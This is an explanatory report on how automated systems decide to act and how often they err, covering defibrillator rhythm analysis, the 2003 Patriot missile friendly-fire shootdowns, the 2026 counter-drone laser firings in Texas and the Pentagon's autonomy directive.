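The devices correctly identified 71 of 73 cases of VF and all 114 normal rhythms. They wrongly advised a shock for 3 of 1,515 non-shockable rhythms. In all three, one part of the heartbeat's signal was so large that the software counted every beat twice. Overall sensitivity was 89.4%. Most of the misses were in the two smallest groups, rapid VT and fine VF, where the devices detected only 2 of 6 and 3 of 6 cases.

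Some of the missed rhythms were near the software's cutoffs. One possible cause was a heart rate just under 150 beats a minute, below which the software doesn't advise a shock for VT. Another was VF at over 500 waves a minute, fast enough to resemble electrical noise from muscles. The researchers say that rhythms likely to cause such errors are more common in children.

Six cases of VT are far too few to judge a 75% goal, and the 73 cases of VF fall well short of the required 200. These were all the cases from nine years of cardiac arrests in a region of 6.7 million people, so regulators who wanted separate goals for children would probably have to combine data from many cities or accept smaller samples.

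### What pressing the button verifies

Early defibrillators needed an operator who could read a heart rhythm. In the 1980s, some American ambulance services began to give defibrillators to crews with less training than paramedics, according to a 1991 American Heart Association statement reproduced in the North Dakota House Human Services Committee's *1999 House Standing Committee Minutes* (1999). The statement reports that survival from ventricular fibrillation rose from 4 of 56 patients to 10 of 38 in suburban King County, Washington, and from 1 of 31 to 12 of 64 in Iowa communities. These before-and-after comparisons were small, but others in the statement also showed improved survival. Automated devices then removed the need for operators to read rhythms, so many more people could use them.

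The person who presses the button on a semi-automatic AED therefore often can't check the classification. In the sea trials of COTSbot, by contrast, researchers could look at a picture and see whether it showed a starfish. Some devices give a trained user more information. One version of the Philips FR3 displays the heart's signal, and its advanced mode lets the user charge the device and deliver a shock manually.

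Before pressing the button, any rescuer can make sure that nobody is touching the patient and check whether the patient has started to move or breathe. FDA lists shocks to bystanders among the harms, and a state health official told the North Dakota committee that touching a patient during a shock could kill. A fully automatic device can warn people to stand clear, but it delivers the shock without waiting for anyone to confirm that they have.

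The button creates another way to miss a shock, as the five Powerheart cases show. A fully automatic model would not have needed the press, but it would not have helped the 11 patients whose pads were still on the liner, because the device could not read their heart rhythms. Even if every rescuer in Boston had been able to read rhythms perfectly, checking each shock could have prevented at most two wrongful ones. The main reason for the button is therefore to protect the people around the patient.

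Direct evidence on which type works better for untrained users is limited. *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons* reports what its researchers called the first comparison of the two. Without any instruction, 226 of 236 participants delivered a shock. After 15 minutes of training, they were significantly faster with both types. A simulated rescue is a fair test of whether people can operate the device, but it can't measure how often bystanders get shocked in a real emergency.

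*The Automatic External Cardioverter-Defibrillator* describes fully automatic devices that stay connected to at-risk patients in hospitals. A doctor approves shocks in advance by setting the circumstances in which the device should respond, and can adapt those settings to the patient. The doctor has more time and knowledge than a bystander prompted to press a flashing shock button, but has to anticipate the rhythm without seeing it.

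### Reading the heart during chest compressions

Chest compressions distort the heart's signal, so rescuers normally stop every two minutes to let the device analyse it. *A Reliable Method for Rhythm Analysis during Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* explains that these pauses make a shock less likely to work and the patient less likely to survive. But two minutes can also be too long to wait, because VF returns in more than half of the patients whose first shock ends it, usually within a minute.

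Analysing the rhythm during compressions would address both problems if the software could work despite the noise. Krasteva, Jekova and colleagues, in *Performance of Heart Rhythm Analysis during Chest Compressions in Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested this on recordings from Paris rescues in 2011. After ten seconds of signal, their software detected 86.8% of VF but correctly classified only 76.4% of asystole. A majority vote of three successive analyses raised these figures to 89.4% and 81.2%. The vote would have raised VF detection to about 95% if the three analyses had been equally accurate and their errors independent, but the errors were not independent, partly because each ten-second window shared eight seconds with the one before.

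A newer system analyses the noisy signal during compressions but checks a clean one before advising a shock. Didon, Jekova and colleagues studied it in 285 Paris patients whose first rhythm was shockable (*Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system with integrated Analyze Whilst Compressing*, 2024). After about a minute of compressions, the software analyses 16 seconds of signal while the rescuer continues. If it finds a shockable rhythm, the device prompts the rescuer to stop and checks the clean signal for five seconds. If it doesn't, compressions continue and the software keeps checking until the usual pause at two minutes.

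During compressions, the first stage labelled 497 rhythms as shockable, and 117 of those labels were wrong. If each label had led to a shock, nearly a quarter of the shocks would have been wrongful. After the second stage, 377 shockable labels remained, and only 3 were wrong. Deferring the decision to the second stage does little harm, because a false alarm at the first stage interrupts compressions for a median of ten seconds. Still, 28% of the patients who had the first-stage analysis had at least one needless pause. The second stage can't recover VF that the first has missed. The two stages together detected 91.4% of VF, compared with 100% in the standard analyses without compressions.

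Across all its analyses, the system met the AHA's goals for VF, asystole and other non-shockable rhythms. It also classified all 16 normal rhythms correctly, but the required sample is 100. The researchers measured the software's decisions, not whether more patients survived. The manufacturer, Schiller Médical, employs some of the researchers behind this study, as well as some behind the one on children and the earlier work on compressions.

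Didon and colleagues compared their Schiller system with cprINSIGHT, which can also stop compressions for a second check when the first result is uncertain. In an earlier study of 365 patients, cprINSIGHT's two stages detected 95.4% of VF but advised shocks for 10 of 398 cases of asystole. The Schiller system advised none in 535 cases. The comparison is only rough because the patients differed, but both systems exceeded the AHA's minimum for each of those rhythms, though their trade-offs differed.

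Another approach is to remove the compression noise before the usual software analyzes the signal. *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal* tested neural networks for this, alone and in combination. Compressions had cut the detection of VF from 100% to about 72%. One network alone raised it to about 94%, but its specificity for normal rhythm, where a wrongful shock could do the most harm, was 98.82%, just below the AHA's 99% threshold. Adding a second stage, whose decision always overrode the first's, raised the detection of VF by only about half a percentage point.

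## Patriot missiles and the shooting down of friendly aircraft

The US Army set a limit on wrongful firings by Patriot, its main air-defence missile system, but the number is secret. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. Between those two incidents, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired at it.

### How a battery classifies and fires

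A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van. Its software follows each object the radar detects, known as a track, and assigns it to a category. The main categories are ballistic missiles, aircraft and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals and so threaten the battery.

According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises a British inquiry, Patriot's software classifies missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including whether the object answers an identification signal. The battery sends out a coded signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. If the transponder is broken, the aircraft doesn't reply, just as an enemy missile wouldn't.

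Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes the system's two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Patriot needs a person's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

Patriot's engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where one object is much easier to mistake for another, and the Army originally told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews began using it in the 1991 Gulf War against Iraqi Scud missiles because those engagements were too fast and complex for a person to control directly. The Army's 1997 field manual, *FM 44-85 Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, told crews to fight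 ballistic missiles in automatic mode.

Bertuccelli (2004), in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a presentation for an MIT course, put the flight time of one type of Iraqi missile at three to four minutes. Detecting the launch, identifying the target and preparing a launcher took 50 to 100 seconds of that. Bertuccelli also estimated that failing to launch could kill thousands of people, while a mistaken launch would kill fewer than ten. If the numbers are 1,000 and ten, the cost rule sets the threshold for firing at about a 1% probability that the target is a hostile missile. That seems to favour the automatic mode, as long as the probability estimate accounts for friendly aircraft.

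### The three incidents of 2003

Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was beginning its descent to its base in Kuwait when the software of a nearby Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew, who had been watching for ballistic missiles, sent an identification signal, received no reply and fired in self-defence. Their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

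Hawley reports that commanders then left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until somebody returned it to "ready".

On 25 March, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar had targeted the aircraft. The pilot assumed the radar was Iraqi and fired a missile at it. The radar belonged to a Patriot battery, but nobody was hurt. In this case, a person decided on the wrongful action, and Patriot was the target.

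On 2 April, a US Navy F/A-18 was flying back to its carrier from a mission near Karbala, Iraq. Newdick (2026), in *Friendly-Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare*, recounts the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. One Patriot battery reported the jet as an Iraqi missile, and another did the same seconds later. Because the reports matched, the operators became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The command centre ordered a launch, and two Patriot missiles shot down the jet, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

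Hawley gives a different account, in which the software tracked a missile that didn't exist, rather than mistaking the F/A-18 for one. Electromagnetic interference between radars had created the false track. The officer directing the batteries ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare to fire. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor flew towards the supposed missile, switched on its seeker and found the F/A-18.

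If Hawley is right, a better transponder would not have saved White, because the battery was trying to identify something that didn't exist. If the same interference had affected both radars, the second battery's report did little to confirm the first. The standby order had given a person control over firing, but the officer used that control without realising it.

### Two of eleven engagements

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that 18% of Patriot engagements in the war were fratricides, meaning attacks on friendly forces. US units made 11 engagements, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so the system's precision was 82%. With so few engagements, chance could have had a large effect, and a standard 95% confidence interval for the fratricide share runs from about 2% to 52%.

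The figure leaves out the F-16 incident, because Patriot didn't fire, and it leaves out false labels that somebody caught in time. The Register's *Patriot missile* quotes Robert Riggs, a reporter who accompanied a Patriot unit. Riggs described screens showing ballistic missiles that didn't exist and friendly aircraft labelled as missiles. A manufacturer's representative ran into one command post shouting "Don't shoot!" The software's false-positive rate must therefore have been higher than the two shootdowns alone suggest.

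The 18% is the share of Patriot's engagements that were against friendly aircraft, not the share of friendly aircraft it fired at. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties in the 30 days of the war and nine enemy missiles that Patriot engaged, a ratio it put at 4,000 to 1. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties. An error budget of one friendly aircraft in ten wars of this size would have required a rate of one in 410,000.

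The number of sorties is only a rough measure of exposure. Some aircraft never came near a battery, while others flew within range of several. Because there were about 60 batteries in the region, the board thought there could have been millions of observations of friendly aircraft. False tracks also created opportunities for error that a count of sorties would miss.

The nine missiles caused no damage or deaths. If they would otherwise have killed more than three people, Patriot saved lives overall. But that wouldn't justify firing at the Tornado if a further check would have shown it was friendly.

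### What the inquiries blamed

The British board concluded that further checks might well have saved the Tornado. The crew had about a minute to decide, and if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. A short delay therefore had high option value. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms.

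The board also blamed the classification rules. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types in use around the world, so they were broad enough to include a Tornado coming in to land. The board thought the criteria should have matched the weapons Iraq was known to have. It also found the rules of engagement too weak, because they allowed a crew to fire in self-defence at a friendly aircraft that the software had misclassified.

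Several other safeguards were missing that night. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through another battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. Nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. That left Mode 4, the encrypted signal, and the board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. McCarthy (2013) points out in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* that the battery was relying on a single means of identification, which failed.

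US Central Command put more weight on the transponder. It concluded that the transponder's failure led Patriot to misidentify the aircraft, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It also found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules of engagement but counted those rules among the causes.

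The accounts also disagree about how much time the crew had. Hawley says it was less than ten seconds, not a minute, though the two figures may measure different parts of the engagement. A crew with a minute could call another unit or watch the aircraft turn, but in ten seconds they could do little more than accept or reject the software's label.

The evidence on the transponder is incomplete too. Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and longstanding critic of Patriot, told The Register that the battery's data recorder had apparently not been running, so nothing could confirm that the crew had sent the identification signal properly. Postol also asked how the software could confuse a subsonic Tornado with a missile flying at twice the speed of sound. The British finding about broad criteria partly answers this. The Defense Science Board saw a wider problem with Mode 4, which had performed very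 poorly in the war and in many earlier exercises. If the problem was that wide, repairing the Tornado's power supply would not have been enough.

The American inquiries into the F/A-18 shootdown disagreed about individual blame. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) quotes a Central Command spokeswoman as saying that no disciplinary action was warranted. According to Hawley, an Army board had recommended that the officer who gave the "ready" order be reprimanded for failing to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

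Hawley's 2007 report traces both shootdowns to decisions made years earlier. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but the Army didn't fully correct the problem or teach crews about it. It trained operators to trust the software, yet assumed they would catch its errors and never tested whether they could.

### A secret limit on wrongful firings

The Army considered 18% unacceptable, but the public could not compare it with the limit the Army had set, because that limit was classified. *Test and Evaluation Plan (TEP) for the Patriot Advanced Capability-3* (Ash, Coard and colleagues, 1996) lists a maximum percentage of "erroneous engagements" for Patriot, but the public copy leaves the number blank. It also omits the percentage of objects that Patriot had to classify correctly and the percentage of ballistic missiles that it could let through.

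The plan postponed the test of erroneous engagements until a later version of the software was ready. Even meeting the limit on the share of engagements that were erroneous might have been a poor guide to performance in Iraq, because that share depends on the mix of objects in the test. The live flights planned for 1996 included 188 hostile aircraft and only 28 friendly ones.

Suppose a system engages 90% of hostile objects and wrongly engages 1% of friendly ones. The table shows what would happen with the 1996 mix and the mix in Iraq.

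| | 1996 live flights | Iraq, 2003 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hostile objects | 188 | 9 |
| Friendly flights | 28 | 41,000 |
| Expected correct engagements | 169 | 8 |
| Expected wrongful engagements | 0.3 | 410 |
| Wrongful share of engagements | 0.2% | 98% |

The same system would be disastrous in the war despite excellent test results. A limit on wrongful firings per friendly flight would have transferred better from the test to the war, but 28 flights are far too few to measure a rate of one in thousands.

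### What changed after 2003

After the F/A-18 incident, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required them to get specific permission for each engagement. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask. The restriction did no harm because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to engage, but nobody could have relied on that when it was imposed. The Air Force still held the authority in 2017.

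The British board recommended more research into how the Tornado's transponder could fail. The commander who reviewed the board's work also recommended testing every aircraft's transponder after take-off and ensuring that any failure triggered a cockpit warning. The Defense Science Board called for repairs to Mode 4, safe corridors for returning aircraft, better data links and more operator control. It did not propose abolishing automatic operation, which it said would be needed against heavy missile attacks. Hawley agrees that people could not keep up if many missiles arrived at once.

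The Army rewrote much of Patriot's software and tried a larger command post, because it no longer thought that two people in a van should decide whether to fire. But when the Army tested these changes in 2006, Hawley found that simulated fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still far too frequent. The test crews were poorly trained, so it is hard to tell how much of the problem was due to the new design.

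By 2017, the Army had added more oversight of firing decisions, accepted that the system could be wrong, and taught operators how to question its classifications. But Hawley reported that training was not much longer than before and that crews still changed jobs before becoming proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

### Friendly fire since 2024

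In December 2024, the US Navy cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18F over the Red Sea after mistaking it for an anti-ship missile. Both crew members ejected safely. The ship nearly shot down a second jet. It was not using Patriots, but some of the causes were similar to those of the Patriot shootdowns. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, investigators found that the data link between the ships and aircraft had repeatedly dropped out. Some identification signals were out of date, and others, including some from Mode 5, were missing from the displays. Mode 5 is a newer identification system that was still in development when the Defense Science Board studied Patriot.

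On 1 March 2026, during the American war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es over Kuwait while Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences and said that all six crew members had survived. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) describes a Congressional Research Service tally that also lists all three as friendly fire. Early rumours blamed a ground-based system, but TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible* relays a Wall Street Journal report, which TWZ could not confirm, that a single Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. If the report is right, the losses are not evidence about Patriot's automatic mode.

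Another American fighter, an F-16, crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, and its pilot ejected and survived. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) quotes Central Command's preliminary finding of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Newdick also mentions a claim that a Patriot missile shot down one of Ukraine's first F-16s because units had failed to coordinate.

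Public accounts describe these losses in more detail than they describe any reforms that followed. Central Command opened investigations into the losses over Kuwait and near Hormuz, but its initial statements did not explain how the misidentifications happened. These cases also do not show whether friendly fire has become more or less common since 2003, which would require comparable counts of friendly flights and engagements.

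## Counter-drone weapons near civilian air traffic

In February 2026, US government personnel in Texas twice fired a laser at something they took for a hostile drone. The first target was apparently a party balloon, and the second was a US border agency drone. Patriot crews had made similar mistakes while watching for incoming missiles in wartime, but the Texas firings happened in peacetime. The first firing was close enough to El Paso's airport that the aviation regulator stopped all flights.

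### How a counter-drone system selects a target

Brigadier General Matthew Ross directs Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work. In an interview with the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, Ross described several layers of sensors, including detectors for the radio link between a drone and its pilot, microphones, day and night cameras, and radars. A passive radar looks for disturbances in signals already in the air instead of sending out its own pulses. It gives a less precise position, but can still alert an operator that something is there.

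Someone then has to decide whether the object is a threat and how to stop it. A jammer blocks the drone's control link, and a cyber takeover lets the defender land the drone somewhere safe. Interceptor drones, lasers and high-powered microwaves damage or disable it. A takeover is the easiest to reverse, because a friendly drone can go back to its owner intact.

A radio link is good evidence of a drone, since birds and balloons don't transmit. But Ross says that attacking the link works less well against modified drones, and a drone on a fibre-optic cable needs no radio link at all. The task force therefore looks for features every drone must have, such as mass and rotors. Birds and balloons also have mass, however. A large bird can return a radar echo about as strong as a small drone's, and the metallic film on a party balloon reflects radar well. In a distant camera image, a drone, bird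 or balloon may be only a few pixels wide. Sensors that are harder for an enemy to evade may therefore produce more false alarms.

Sensors may correctly identify a friendly drone as a drone, but the operator can't tell from its shape and movement who is flying it. The operator needs other information, such as an identification signal or a list of authorised flights.

Drone counts show how often these decisions might arise. Officials told Congress that sensors had detected more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of the southern border in the last six months of 2024, according to the Associated Press's *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026). Breaking Defense (2026) reports 230 drone incursions over US military installations in the year to September 2024 and about 420 in the following year. Neither figure comes with an estimate of how many sightings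 were not drones. At the border rate, a laser that fired at every detection would fire wrongly about 54 times a year if only one detection in 1,000 was a balloon or a friendly drone.

Ross gives no detection or false-alarm rates, but says the task force has introduced a common test standard so that it can compare a system tested in Nevada with one tested in Lithuania. The task force also gives a badge to products that perform as their makers describe. Such a badge doesn't necessarily require a minimum level of performance, so a maker that claimed nothing about false alarms might have no false-alarm limit to meet. A system with a low false-alarm rate in a desert may also have a higher one on a coast with many gulls.

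### Who may authorise a shot

US law divides the authority to stop drones among agencies. *Airspace Closure Over Laser Weapon Use A Glaring Example Of Drone Defense* (Altman, 2026) describes the two main statutes. Section 130i allows the military to protect its installations and missions inside the country, but not to police the airspace in general. Section 124n gives the homeland security and justice departments limited authority to protect particular sites. Congress has since extended some of that authority to trained state and local agencies.

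In December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed guidance that lets base commanders act before a drone crosses the fence line and use certified contractors as operators. The heads of the armed services can designate more sites as protected based on a risk assessment, and commanders had 60 days to write local procedures, according to ExecutiveGov. As Altman and ExecutiveGov describe them, these rules cover who may act and where, but they don't set a probability threshold for firing on an object.

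The military and the border agency must also coordinate with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the civil aviation regulator, before introducing new counter-drone technology. The agencies had argued for months about whether "coordinate" meant getting the FAA's permission or only informing it, according to the trade site DroneXL. They had not agreed when the first laser was fired.

### The two firings in Texas

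The laser was a LOCUST, a 20-kilowatt weapon made by AeroVironment. In January 2026, Hegseth agreed to lend it to the Department of Homeland Security, according to Fox News. The department's border agency, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), then used it near Fort Bliss, an Army base beside El Paso. Aerospace News reports that a military task force had trained the CBP operators, and that the FAA and the Pentagon had planned to discuss the risks to aircraft on 20 February. FAA officials had warned that they would close the airspace if they didn't get enough time and information for their review.

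CBP fired before that meeting. Late on 10 February, the FAA closed the airspace around El Paso for what it said would be ten days, then reopened it within hours. Mexico News Daily's *CBP anti-drone laser reportedly triggered El Paso airspace closure* quotes a New York Times report that the White House had directed the reopening. DroneXL reports 14 cancelled commercial flights. Medical evacuation flights had to divert to Las Cruces, about 45 miles away, according to NPR's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026).

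Accounts of the shot conflict. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed the closure on a Mexican cartel's drone and said "the threat has been neutralized". Unnamed officials gave reporters other versions, including one to CNN that involved four balloons. The table also includes a later account from DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026).

| Account | Who fired | What the laser hit |
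|---|---|---|
| Duffy's public statement | not specified | a cartel drone, by implication |
| Official quoted by NPR | CBP | apparently one Mylar party balloon |
| Official quoted by Fox News | CBP | one balloon |
| Sources quoted by CNN | the military in one version, CBP in another | four Mylar balloons |
| DefenseScoop | CBP | Mylar balloons |
| Associated Press | CBP | nothing |

The balloon accounts are more convincing than the others. They come from several news organisations, although some may share a source. 3DTested, a weak source, relays a Wall Street Journal report that people who analysed the debris thought it probably came from party balloons. If there was debris, the laser hit something. Associated Press gives no source for its statement that the shot missed, but repeated it in a later version carried by Fortune (2026). It may have meant only that the laser hit no drone.

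The firing was a wrongful action whether it hit or missed, because the target was a balloon. A miss could have been more dangerous than a hit, since the beam would have continued past the balloon. In 2024, an official at US Northern Command, which oversees the military's domestic counter-drone work, raised that risk for passing aircraft, satellites and "hikers up on a hill".

The second firing came about two weeks later near Fort Hancock, roughly 50 miles southeast of El Paso. This time soldiers operated the laser, and they shot down a drone that CBP had launched without telling the military's border task force. In a joint statement, the agencies called the drone "seemingly threatening" and said that no commercial aircraft were nearby. The FAA extended an existing flight restriction over the area until 24 June, but airline flights continued.

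The date of this incident and the type of drone are uncertain. Altman and Newdick (2026), in *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small*, date it to Wednesday 25 February, while the Associated Press version in Fortune gives Thursday. Officials told Altman and Newdick that the drone was small, but DroneXL reports a price of about $30 million from congressional aides, which would fit a large surveillance aircraft much better. The officials' description is more direct evidence, but neither account identifies the model.

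People made both decisions to fire. The software's role is unclear because no account describes how it labelled either object or what the operators saw on their screens. Near Fort Bliss, either the software or the operators may have mistaken a balloon for a drone. Near Fort Hancock, the object really was a drone, so even a classifier that recognised drones perfectly would not have prevented the shot, though a message from CBP beforehand probably would have.

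Lawmakers from both parties criticised the lack of coordination. On 13 March, Senator Tammy Duckworth asked the inspectors general of three departments to investigate both firings (Shepardson, 2026, *Senator seeks US watchdog probe into Texas drone incidents*). Duffy had denied that poor communication caused the El Paso closure and defended the FAA's decision to impose it.

### What the April agreement covered

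On 10 April, the FAA and the Pentagon announced a safety agreement on the laser, which they had tested on 7 and 8 March at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The FAA said that the weapon had proper safety controls and did not pose "undue risk to passenger aircraft" (FAA, 2026).

DefenseScoop reports that in one of the test's two main parts, testers fired the laser at the fuselage of a retired Boeing 767 for several seconds at the laser's maximum effective range. Defence officials said this did no damage. DroneXL relays a New York Times report that an FAA official considered the risk to an aircraft minimal even if the beam hit it directly, although the public statement didn't say so.

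The other part concerned an automatic shut-off. Testers flew several aircraft behind simulated targets to show that the laser would not fire when it detected an aircraft's signal. At one point it also shut down unexpectedly, and the testers found that it had picked up an airliner approaching Albuquerque, miles from the range. Colonel Scott McLellan, the task force's deputy director, said "you almost have to force it to fire".

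The shut-off resembles the Felixer's pet tag, because it blocks a shot whatever the operator believes about the target. If it depends on the aircraft's own signal, a broken transponder, like the one the British Tornado apparently had in 2003, could defeat it. McLellan said the laser also did not fire in scenarios with unknown aircraft, so it may have other ways to detect them. Two days of testing can show that the shut-off works, but that is too little time to establish how rarely it fails.

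Neither part of the test measured how often operators mistake a balloon or a friendly drone for a hostile one. A balloon sends no signal, so the shut-off would not have protected the one near El Paso. The shut-off could have protected the CBP drone only if that drone was sending a signal the laser recognised. The public statement contains no limit on misidentification. The agreement might contain one, but the task force declined to release it and the FAA did not respond to DefenseScoop's request for a copy.

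The argument for putting passenger aircraft first is still good. Destroying a balloon does almost no harm in itself, so the main risk of shooting at one is to whatever is behind or below it. If a stray beam can't hurt anyone, the cost rule allows operators to fire at objects that are fairly likely to be balloons. The argument is much weaker for friendly drones, which are expensive and may be helping a rescue or a police operation. It also leaves out the disruption if the FAA closes an airport every time somebody fires.

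The departments of defence, transportation, homeland security, energy and justice reached a broader agreement in November 2026. The FAA will assess the safety of each proposed system and may restrict airspace if it wants more protection (Vincent, 2026, *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*). The agreement covers systems other than lasers, such as jammers, which can disrupt the radar, communications and satellite navigation of passing airliners. The departments didn't publish the text of this agreement either. Announcing it, Hegseth said the military had shown on the southern border that lasers could operate "rapidly and safely alongside civilian aviation". That claim is hard to reconcile with the February firings unless he meant only what happened after them.

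### Pressure to approve systems faster

While the FAA gained a clearer role, Hegseth pressed the military to approve counter-drone systems faster. A memorandum dated 28 September told officials to treat delay as an operational risk (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Officials who refuse a request must send written reasons to Ross's task force. Officials may grant interim approval when tests support "low or manageable risk", according to *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), which reproduces a Pentagon announcement. A corrected version of the memorandum, dated 5 November, requires officials to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

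Recording the consequences of inaction is sensible, because a slow approval can let through a drone that kills people. But the published accounts don't mention a similar record of approvals that led to wrongful firings. An official who sees a running count of only one kind of error will tend to reduce that kind.

The September memorandum also ends repeat weapons safety reviews for the same system, configuration and use, unless a material change creates a new risk. This avoids duplicated work but leaves open what counts as a material change for a weapon whose software keeps changing. Ross describes an interceptor drone called Bumblebee that recognises targets automatically and can improve over a year through software updates alone. An update that helps it recognise more drones could also make it attack more birds, and a reviewer would see no change in the hardware.

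### Directive 3000.09 sets a process

The Department of Defense's general rules for such weapons are in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Judging by public accounts, the Texas laser was operating as a semi-autonomous weapon at most.

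Both kinds of weapon must be designed so that the people in charge of them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. The weapons must also undergo realistic testing, including against an enemy trying to defeat them. Once they are in service, someone must monitor them for changes in design or surroundings that call for more tests.

Autonomous weapons generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to non-targets. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or environment requires a new review. The deputy defence secretary can waive the whole procedure when there is an urgent military need.

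Many counter-drone weapons don't need this senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. Autonomous weapons that defend a staffed base against sudden or overwhelming attacks are also exempt if they fire only at equipment and an operator can intervene. Jammers are usually exempt too, because they apply non-lethal force without a physical strike. The testing requirements still apply to all of these systems.

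The public directive specifies who must be satisfied with a weapon but sets no maximum rate of wrongful firings. It calls for "sufficient confidence" in a weapon and defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", without defining "acceptable". One senior office must oversee the creation of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", so the Pentagon may have set numbers for individual weapons elsewhere, as the Army did in secret for Patriot.

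Its definition of an unintended engagement also fits the Texas incidents poorly. The term covers force against objects that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets". The soldiers at Fort Hancock intended to hit the drone but were wrong about whose it was, so a reviewer could reasonably argue for counting the incident or leaving it out. The definition of "wrongful action" used here clearly includes it.

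Officials and outside experts also disagree about what the directive requires of people. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a statement that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive's text permits weapons that fire without a person approving each target, though the statement may describe how the military has used its weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no agreed definition. In 2016, US diplomats said the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the weapon and the situation.

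On 5 June 2026, a White House memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised version by early December. The revision may be late, or it may have been completed but not published.

Congress may add its own requirements. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would put the review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also make the military create a repository of failures and near misses and keep records of how weapons select targets. Reviewers could then count the balloons and friendly drones that operators nearly shot, as well as those they shot. The draft gives much of the checking to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose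 budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two thirds.

### Whether the machine should fire sooner

The argument for autonomous engagement is strongest when many drones attack at once. *Defining Autonomy*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones at Ukrainian cities in October 2025, roughly 170 a day. People can't study each object for long at that rate, especially when the drones arrive in groups. The essay also argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is already using autonomous systems and learning from each engagement.

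Suppose 40 drones are a minute away and an operator needs five seconds to check each one. The operator can check only 12 before the rest arrive. But a laser that has to hold its beam on each drone for five seconds can also stop only about 12, and the operator could check the next drone while the laser burns the current one. Removing the operator would therefore help little with a laser. It would help much more with a large battery of interceptors, or with a microwave weapon that disables many drones at once.

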